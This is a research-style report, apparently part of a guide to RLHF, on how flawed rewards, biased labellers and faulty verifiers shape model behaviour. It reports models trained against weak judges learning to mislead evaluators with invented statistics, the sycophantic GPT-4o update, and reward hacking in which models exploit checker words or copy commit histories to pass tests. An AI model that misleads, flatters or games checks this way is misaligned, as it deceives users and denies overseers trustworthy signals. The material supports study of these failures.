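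Thirty-five evaluators hired through Upwork had three minutes to judge each argument and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last column below covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

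| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Question answering, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

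The models' correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

The evaluators worked about as hard as before. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Those judging arguments used their full three minutes in both conditions, but in that time they could check little more than a quotation or two. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

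Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations that evaluators found convincing. The trained model's incorrect programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators resorted to testing them. One such program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS.

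In a further run, the researchers based the training reward on correct answers. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What limits the finding

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found two serious problems in the question-answering experiments. The reward models scored each argument without the passage, so they could not check whether it was true. The language model received only the beginning of the passage during training, and GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of these shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could seldom work out the right answer and was not rewarded for finding it, so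 persuasion was the main way to score higher.

Counting how often the models chose each letter would have exposed the problem. In the critics' rerun, each trained model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with the full passages, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the same model and prompt without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

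The critics retested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code cut off only about 30–35% of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. The original researchers replied that they had limited the information on purpose, because real evaluators also lack time to check long documents. But their paper does not mention the shortened passages or the missing text, and it presents the set-up as standard practice.

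The human results still show that training against a judge that cannot check facts can produce answers that fool people who can check only a few. They do not show how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the models were small and the evaluators worked under short time limits and could only mark an answer right or wrong. For the tenants' assistant, the comparable risk is a labeller who never looks up the statute a letter cites, and so has no more information about the law than those reward models had about the passage.

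### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and note that this has happened in commercial products that learned from users' feedback. The best-documented case of feedback making a product more sycophantic is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

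The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's answers, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

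A small change in the mix of rewards can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.1 lower than a plain one, while users' ratings score it 1 higher. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer goes from 0.1 behind in total reward to 0.1 ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the two answers equally often, the share of flattering answers rises from 27% to 73%.

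Before the release, the new version's results on OpenAI's standard test sets, including those for behaviour, generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the positive user data. It released the update, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

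The user trial could not have settled the question, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had entered the training reward. If people rate flattery highly, their ratings will reinforce it in training and then raise the model's score in the test. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answer, since that person is likely to favour their own belief. Users who give thumbs ratings are judging answers to their own prompts. The idea is untested, and the GPT-4o case cannot confirm it because OpenAI changed several things at once.

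By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a longer account on 2 May, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight.

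### Four checks for a shared error

A developer can look for shared errors with matched pairs, items with known answers, expert re-marking and a comparison of approval with correctness.

To test labellers with matched pairs, the developer lists features that should not affect the choice, such as padding in a letter to a landlord. They prepare two versions of each letter with the same content, one of them padded, and show them in random order. About 200 pairs, each judged once, give an 80% chance of detecting a 60% preference for the padded version. Detecting a 55% preference with the same probability takes about 800 pairs. The developer should run the reward model on the same pairs. If labellers show no preference and the reward model favours padding, the fault arose in training. If both favour padding, the developer should start with the labels.

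Testing whether labellers reward agreement with the user requires changing the prompt as well. Suppose one tenant writes that a landlord has 14 days to return a deposit, and another writes 30. The law is the same for both, so the labeller should prefer the same answer each time. A labeller who favours 14 days for the first tenant and 30 for the second is rewarding agreement, while one who favours 30 for both may have the law wrong. These errors need different remedies but can be hard to tell apart in ordinary comparisons.

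Items with known answers should include attractive wrong answers, such as a fluent letter with a false deadline next to a clumsy one with the right deadline. A labeller can pass an easy screening test and still fail on these. Wen, Zhong and colleagues started with 45 question-answering evaluators, gave each ten practice items, and dropped ten people, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining 35 accepted 41–47% of the wrong answers even before the model was trained with reinforcement learning. The developer should also keep adding wrong answers from the latest model, because its mistakes may be harder to spot than those of older versions.

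For expert re-marking, the developer gives a random sample of finished comparisons to lawyers, who have plenty of time and access to the law but do not know the original choices. The direction of the corrections matters as much as their number. Suppose the lawyers reverse 60 labels, and the labeller had picked the longer letter in 45 of them. If the lawyers themselves prefer long and short letters about equally often, independent slips would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand samples. Lawyers can share mistakes too, so the developer should ask them to cite the rule behind each correction.

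The developer should also show a few lawyers exactly what the reward model receives and ask them whether it is enough to judge the answer. This check would have revealed the missing passages in the question-answering experiment within minutes.

The last check follows the model through training. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $s$ the share of correct answers that labellers accept, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they accept. Their overall approval rate is

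$$A = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct ($c$), and labellers accept 80% of its correct answers ($s$) and 30% of its wrong ones ($f$). They then approve 55% of all answers. Approval rises to 65% if the model improves until 70% of its answers are correct, or if the model does not improve but labellers accept 50% of its wrong answers. The developer can distinguish these cases only by using items with known answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in $f$ from 30% to 50%, they need about 95 wrong answers at each of the two stages they compare. If $f$ is rising, they should stop training and inspect the answers that labellers now accept.

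### Correcting a bias without overshooting

Once a developer has found a bias, they can add training pairs that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer showed the unwanted feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, keeping the chosen answer as the winner. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their RewardBench scores. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

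It rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. The reward models had favoured flattery less than people did and lists about as much, so training against these features overcorrected. A developer should measure each bias separately before adding training pairs to counter it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is $\beta\log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if $m_1$ is not larger than $m_0$. In the 60% example this is 0.405, equal to the gap that the labellers' tilt created. Subtracting it returns agreement to the starting model's level but no lower. The method must reliably detect both the false belief and the agreement, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues have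 not tested their version in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

Neither correction supplies knowledge that the labellers lacked. If labellers accept false deadlines because they have three minutes and no access to the law, the developer has to give them more time and the relevant statute, or send those letters to a lawyer.

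## Separating mistakes from real differences of view

With more time and the relevant statute, labellers can resolve a disagreement about a deadline, but not one about whether a letter to a landlord should threaten legal action in its first line. If six out of ten tenants prefer a firm letter to a friendly one, the developer has to find out why the other four disagreed before acting on the result.

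### Going back to the labellers

Repeating an item is only one of several checks that can narrow down the cause.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair some weeks later | The labeller switches | A slip or a weak preference |
| Swap the letters' positions | The labeller picks the left-hand letter both times | A habit, with little attention to the text |
| Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | The labeller switches | Sensitivity to wording |
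| Add a missing fact, such as how often the landlord has ignored the tenant | The split disappears | Ambiguity |
| Ask for reasons, with both letters in view | The reasons rest on a false belief | A mistake |
| Compare groups of labellers | Private renters and council tenants choose differently | A difference of view, or of knowledge |

No single check is conclusive. A labeller who always picks the left-hand letter passes the repeat test if the order never changes. Two groups may differ because one knows the law better. But if a labeller makes the same choice weeks later, keeps it when the wording changes, has all the facts and gives a reason that isn't mistaken, the developer should treat the disagreement as a difference of view.

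In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimate what such checks cost. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each labeller's items, with at least 20 other items in between. On a job of 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250. A full study, which relabels 20–30% of the items after a week or two and interviews 10 to 20 labellers, adds at least half to the budget. The interviews can find differences in interpretation that repeats miss. For example, one labeller may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean supportive, a disagreement that calls for clearer instructions.

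### What labellers disagree about

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) reviews several schemes, from 2021 onwards, for classifying the causes of disagreement. They broadly attribute it to the labeller, the text or the circumstances of the task. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) keeps a similar division and separates random from systematic variation, because a model can learn only the systematic kind.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined preference labels in two datasets of real requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Labellers preferred opposite answers on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the pairs with opposite preferences and identified ten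 causes of disagreement, several of which can apply to the same pair. The table shows six of the causes, and the other four concern refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, often in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

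Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between labellers come from individual preferences, not labelling mistakes. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that mistakes explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements. However, the study's list of causes has no category for a labeller's slip. Its "Errors" category covers faults in the model's answers, which labellers may miss or weigh differently. Zhang and colleagues also inferred the causes from the texts, so if two answers differ in length, the disagreement will look like a dispute about length even when the dissenting labeller clicked the wrong button.

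The amount of disagreement also does not rule out mistakes. If four labellers each made mistakes independently on 12% of pairs, 40% of pairs would have at least one dissenter, which is about the rate in MultiPref. The study gives good reason to investigate style, but only having the same people label the same pairs again could show how much of the disagreement is stable.

### Differences that follow the labeller

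There is no reason to expect slips to vary with a person's education or politics, so when ratings do, that suggests a real difference of view. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in judgements of harm. They had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible), and deliberately chose many borderline prompts. On average, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while participants who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ones.

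These effects were real but small. The content of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, while the labellers' traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Some of the difference between labellers may reflect how freely they use the top of the scale. A developer who recruits a balanced panel therefore gets a fairer average, but still can't use a particular user's age or politics to predict what they want.

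### Does the label record a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues draw on psychology and survey research to ask whether a disputed label expresses any preference at all. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question at different times. Later experiments found that people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" instead of a "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' responses into four types and apply this classification to PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language models' answers in conversation. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt.

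| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested handling | Cases in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question, interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | Fix the task or screen labellers | 4 |
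| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Use for training | 1 |

One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the same neutral answer can seem balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared each person's ratings on seven pairs of similar ones. They judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words, and on those pairs 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.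 In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but 7.9% of the paired ratings scored the other prompt more than 15 points higher.

The more consistent half of the PluriHarms labellers gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report, as their main result, that removing the inconsistent labellers reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They infer that the standard practice of combining all the ratings mixes real values with unstable answers, which makes models too permissive.

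### What inconsistency can prove

The PRISM cases show that some scores mean very little, but not how many, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for their conflicting scores. The paper also reports that 136 of 683 similar pairs in PRISM received conflicting scores, but only 65 of these involved identical answers, and people may reasonably score two different answers to the same prompt differently. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, with a conflict rate of 55% instead of 20%, so neither rate is safe to quote.

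The evidence is thinnest for value judgements, where the researchers expect the most trouble. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or matters of fact. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified none of those as a non-attitude. Their classification also depended partly on whether they thought anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so greetings were almost certain to count as non-attitudes. Yet a person who scores "Hi there!" at 10 and later at 100 might still prefer it to an insult every time. Asking for comparisons instead of scores would show whether that preference is stable.

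The 13-point result has a more serious problem, because its measure of inconsistency does not involve asking anyone the same thing twice. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, the researchers computed

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of that person's ratings}}$$

They read a ratio near 1 as a sign of "weakly structured or absent preferences". But PluriHarms deliberately varies the severity of prompts within a theme. Suppose one labeller rates all five privacy prompts 90, while another rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in exact order of severity. If the expected variance for both equals the variance of the second set, their ratios are 0 and 1. The second labeller then counts as inconsistent because their ratings reflect the differences in severity.

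Ratings with a high average also have less room to vary. On a scale from 0 to 100, ratings that average 50 can have a variance of up to 2,500, but ratings that average 90 can have a variance of at most 900. This limit alone would tend to make harsher labellers look more consistent.

The 18.6% figure is also doubtful. The researchers repeatedly drew five labellers per prompt and compared majority verdicts. Removing the less consistent half of the labellers changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%, while removing the more consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding these counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Many of these prompts are borderline, so any change of panel will reverse some verdicts. Removing a random half of the labellers would show how many.

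A labeller who contradicts themselves may still have a preference. Someone who picks A over B 75% of the time will repeat their choice with probability $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, compared with 50% for someone who has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per labeller. That is enough to spot a random clicker among careful labellers, but it takes about 120 repeated items to have an 80% chance of telling 62.5% from 50%. They accept that a 75% leaning can be worth training on, and say that nobody has yet shown whether their filters improve a reward model. Repeating some items is still good advice, because a leaning and a lack of preference can't be told apart from a single click.

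### Defending a choice they did not make

People may also fail to notice when someone misreports their choice to them, an effect called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it with 50 people recruited on Prolific, a site for online studies. Each person compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and explained ten of their choices on a separate page. For four of those ten, the page showed only the answer they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

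Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which confuses Lucifer with a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Many participants' explanations suggest that they did have a preference. In 34.5% of the swaps, the person raised no objection but described the answer they had originally chosen. The explanation drew on the swapped answer in only 21%, and was too vague to trace in 35.5%. Language models did most of this sorting. Missing a swap shows that someone either did not check the page against their memory or trusted the page more. It does not show whether they would choose the same answer again, and Wu leaves repeat tests to future work.

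The 91% is not an error rate for labels, because ordinary labelling software does not swap people's choices. The study is more useful as a warning about explanations, because if people can justify an answer they rejected, the reasons they write after choosing are weak evidence of why they chose. A developer should keep both answers on screen while asking labellers for their reasons, or, as Wu suggests, have them state their criteria before they choose.

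### What one score does to a split

Even when the developer has good evidence of a real difference of view, a standard reward model gives each answer only one score. Suppose the tenants' assistant can end its reply after the letter (answer A) or add a paragraph on free legal help (answer B). Suppose also that 51% of tenants can afford a lawyer and find the paragraph slightly tedious, so they rate their satisfaction, from 0 to 1, at 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. The other 49% cannot afford a lawyer and rate A at 0 and B at 1. Average satisfaction is about 0.31 with A and 0.75 with B.

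If everyone clicks on the answer they prefer, A gets 51% of the clicks. The best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or 0.04, in A's favour. A model that starts from an even split will choose A 60% of the time after reinforcement learning with a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.01$ it will choose A 98% of the time, so almost half the users will nearly always lose the paragraph they need, while the rest avoid a small annoyance.

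Real reward models can also favour one answer more strongly than the labels justify. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's averaged ratings. The average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair was 1.57 where labellers agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where labellers strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34, closer to the figure for an agreed winner than to the figure for a tie.

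Clicks can reflect the strength of a preference if people with weak preferences sometimes pick the option they like less. Suppose a tenant picks A over B with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u_A - u_B)\big)$, where $u_A$ and $u_B$ are their satisfaction scores and a higher $s$ means they pick the option they prefer more consistently. With $s = 5$, the 51% who prefer A pick it only 62% of the time, the 49% who prefer B pick it 99% of the time, and B wins 68% of all clicks. With $s = 50$, nearly all clicks match the tenant's preference, and A wins again. Some inconsistency among labellers is therefore useful, because it reveals that they care less.

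### The Borda count hidden in the reward model

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but does not reach the reward model. In the example above, it is whether the tenant can afford a lawyer. They prove that a reward model then ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labellers who choose $a$ over $b$, with $p(a,a)$ set to one half. For $m$ possible answers,

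$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_b p(a,b)$$

This is the average share of the vote that $a$ wins. To see where it comes from, suppose that every pair appears equally often and there is plenty of data. Bradley-Terry training stops when the slope of the loss is zero, which requires, for every answer,

$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b p(a,b) = m\,BC(a)$$

The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every answer, so one answer scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

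This rule is a majority vote when there are two answers, but with more, the result depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose we add answer C, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, and everyone clicks on what they prefer. The 51% still prefer A to both B and C, the 49% prefer both to A, and everyone prefers B to C. Bradley-Terry then scores B about 0.71 higher than A, because B wins every vote against C while A wins only 51%. It predicts that 67% of people would choose B over A, although 51% prefer A. Adding a misspelt copy of A would put A back in front.

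Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example with three answers, the 51% could claim to prefer the misspelt C to B. B's average share would fall to 49%, and A would win.

### How far average satisfaction can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible damage. They define distortion as

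$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{best achievable average satisfaction}}{\text{average satisfaction under the trained model}}$$

and take the worst case over all possible populations. Choosing A over B in the tenants' example gives a ratio of $0.745/0.306$, about 2.4. If each person supplies only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

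where $s$ is again the sharpness of people's choices. At $s = 5$ this is about 2.5, so in the worst case users get 40% of the satisfaction they could have had. Better algorithms cannot remove this limit, because the clicks do not contain enough information. If A wins 62% of the clicks, perhaps everyone mildly prefers A, or perhaps 62% love it and 38% hate it.

Asking the same people again can distinguish those two populations. People in the first would repeat their choices about 53% of the time, and people in the second would nearly always repeat theirs. A filter that discards inconsistent labellers would remove the first group, although everyone in it prefers A.

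RLHF can still do worse than this limit. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its worst-case distortion is at least about $s$, roughly twice the limit. With a cap on that movement, the distortion can grow exponentially in $s$. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback stays at about $s/2$ in both settings. This method looks for the mix of answers that does best in head-to-head votes against any rival mix.

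A method with a better guarantee can still give a worse result. In the example with A, B and the misspelt C, A wins every head-to-head vote by 51 to 49, so Nash learning chooses A. The Borda count chooses B, which leaves people more satisfied on average. The theory also treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited data. Researchers disagree about how far the theory applies to ordinary RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) cites a reply subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

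### Choosing a response to real disagreement

Majority voting is the usual way to settle disagreements between labellers. It takes little effort, removes careless mistakes, and produces the single default that a product often needs. The main objection, as the tenants' example shows, is that a vote ignores how much people care. Defenders of voting can reply that votes are easy to count, whereas nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's. That is a fair argument for voting on small matters such as headings, but a weak one when the people outvoted could lose their homes.

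Xu and colleagues want developers to keep the whole spread of labels, and two other groups have built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer. The one built by Zhang and colleagues was better than standard reward models at telling pairs of answers that labellers disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that penalising answers with a wide range of predicted scores made their reward model much less likely to give the higher score to answers that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

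Ghafouri and colleagues object that keeping a spread of answers may preserve careless ones as if they reflected values. Repeating some items addresses much of that objection. A harder problem is that the assistant must still send one reply. Xu and colleagues compare this with a court, which issues one ruling and publishes the dissents. They also suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much less satisfied a minority is than it would be with a model built for it. In the tenants' example, that loss is 1 under answer A. A related method, MaxMin-RLHF, optimises for the worst-served group and would favour answer B.

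Separate or personal models avoid the need for a vote among labellers. Li and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual labellers significantly improved their predictions of harm ratings. But a personal model needs data from each user, whose preferences must be stable enough to learn, and it may learn to flatter. It also lets the user decide matters that affect other people, such as whether the model gives instructions for sabotaging a reactor. Supporters can limit personalisation to choices that affect only the user, such as length and format. These were among the most common causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and a simple setting can handle both.

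For the remaining cases, a developer can write and publish a rule. Zhang and colleagues describe developers who prefer a consistent policy, such as asking for clarification whenever a prompt is ambiguous. An open process can help people agree on the wording, and Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on divisive political questions. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and may respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They suggest checking these endorsements against concrete trade-offs. For the tenants' assistant, that means showing people the letters with and without the paragraph on legal help, and telling them who would go without it.

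## Using tests, AI judges and written rules in place of labellers

Once the developer of the tenants' assistant has written a rule about the paragraph on legal help, labellers don't have to check every letter against it. A program can look for the paragraph, or a language model can judge whether it suits the case. Developers now get much of their training signal from substitutes like these. People still write the test, the principle or the rubric, and a single mistake in one can affect thousands of labels.

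### Answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program sets the reward. It extracts the model's final answer and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, then gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Nobody reads the output, but people still choose the problems, supply the reference answers or tests, and decide which differences between answers matter.

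Many developers train on these rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer $i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A group in which every answer gets the same reward teaches the model nothing.

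The checking programs make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such mistakes. Rules that compare answers with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones. On mathematics they accept 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, but on general science only 35% to 58%. The acceptance rate also depends heavily on settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Tests of code more often err by accepting wrong programs, because they try only some of the possible inputs.

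A developer can send only the rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion, an approach that *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) calls an appeal. Gupta and Joshi report that one such system improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.

### Errors in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard it is to write a correct test. In each of its 500 problems, a model receives a real bug report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests check its fix. Three software engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them.

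OpenAI had picked those 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole set. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of all 500. In its summary, OpenAI attributes the flaws to tests that reject correct solutions, but in its detailed results it also faults the problem descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. In one of these, they imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description does not mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

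Many of these flaws arise because the description allows several solutions but the test accepts only one. A model can still pass if it has seen the original fix, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

OpenAI then recommended a harder test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and engineers working in parallel judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so any flaws the filter missed would raise the figure.

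A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would therefore score about 70%. The best models reach 80.3%, so they must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests that accept incomplete fixes. Models may also pass broken tasks by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

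### What a wrong test teaches

Suppose a developer uses the `get_annotation` problem for training. The model writes eight fixes, of which four are correct, but only one of those four happens to use the required name. With a sound test, each correct fix would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With the actual test, the fix with the required name has an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven have −0.38 each, so training discourages three correct fixes as much as the four wrong ones.

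If errors are random, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $\rho^+$ be the share of wrong answers that a test accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. A wrong answer then earns $\rho^+$ on average and a correct one $1-\rho^-$, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If both error rates equal $e$, $J$ is $1-2e$, the same factor by which flipped comparisons shrink a preference. Learning slows as $J$ falls, stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative.

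In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and flipped some of the rewards. Flipping every reward in a random 20% of groups left the score within 1 point of the clean result, although the confidence interval allows a loss of nearly 3 points. Flipping 10% of individual answers lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864. When a 4-billion-parameter language model predicted the test results, rather than a program running the tests, the best score was only 0.704, in a single run. These results support the title's claim better for random flips than for the small AI judge.

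A real test tends to make the same mistake every time, and a model can learn to exploit that. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a checker that also rewarded any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound working and then stopped improving, because it received full reward whether or not its answer was right. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like code and then an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. The checker's initial error rate is a poor predictor of collapse, since Egashira and colleagues saw total collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong answers.

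Some flaws in tests do little damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines errors that were already in a real set of programming tests, not added by researchers. In Gupta and Joshi's results, tests that let wrong programs through inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but hardly changed accuracy on other problems. A rising reward therefore doesn't prove that the model is improving.

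### AI feedback from written principles

No program can check whether an assistant refused a dangerous request well, but people can often describe what they want. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a list of written principles in two stages. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second, the model writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. Developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on human ones. In the original version, the principles replaced labellers only for harmlessness, and people still compared answers for helpfulness.

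An AI judge can also give a probability instead of a single choice. If it assigns answer A a probability of 0.8, the reward model learns the same score gap as it would if 80% of labellers had chosen A. But 0.8 is the judge's confidence, which can be far from the share of people who prefer A.

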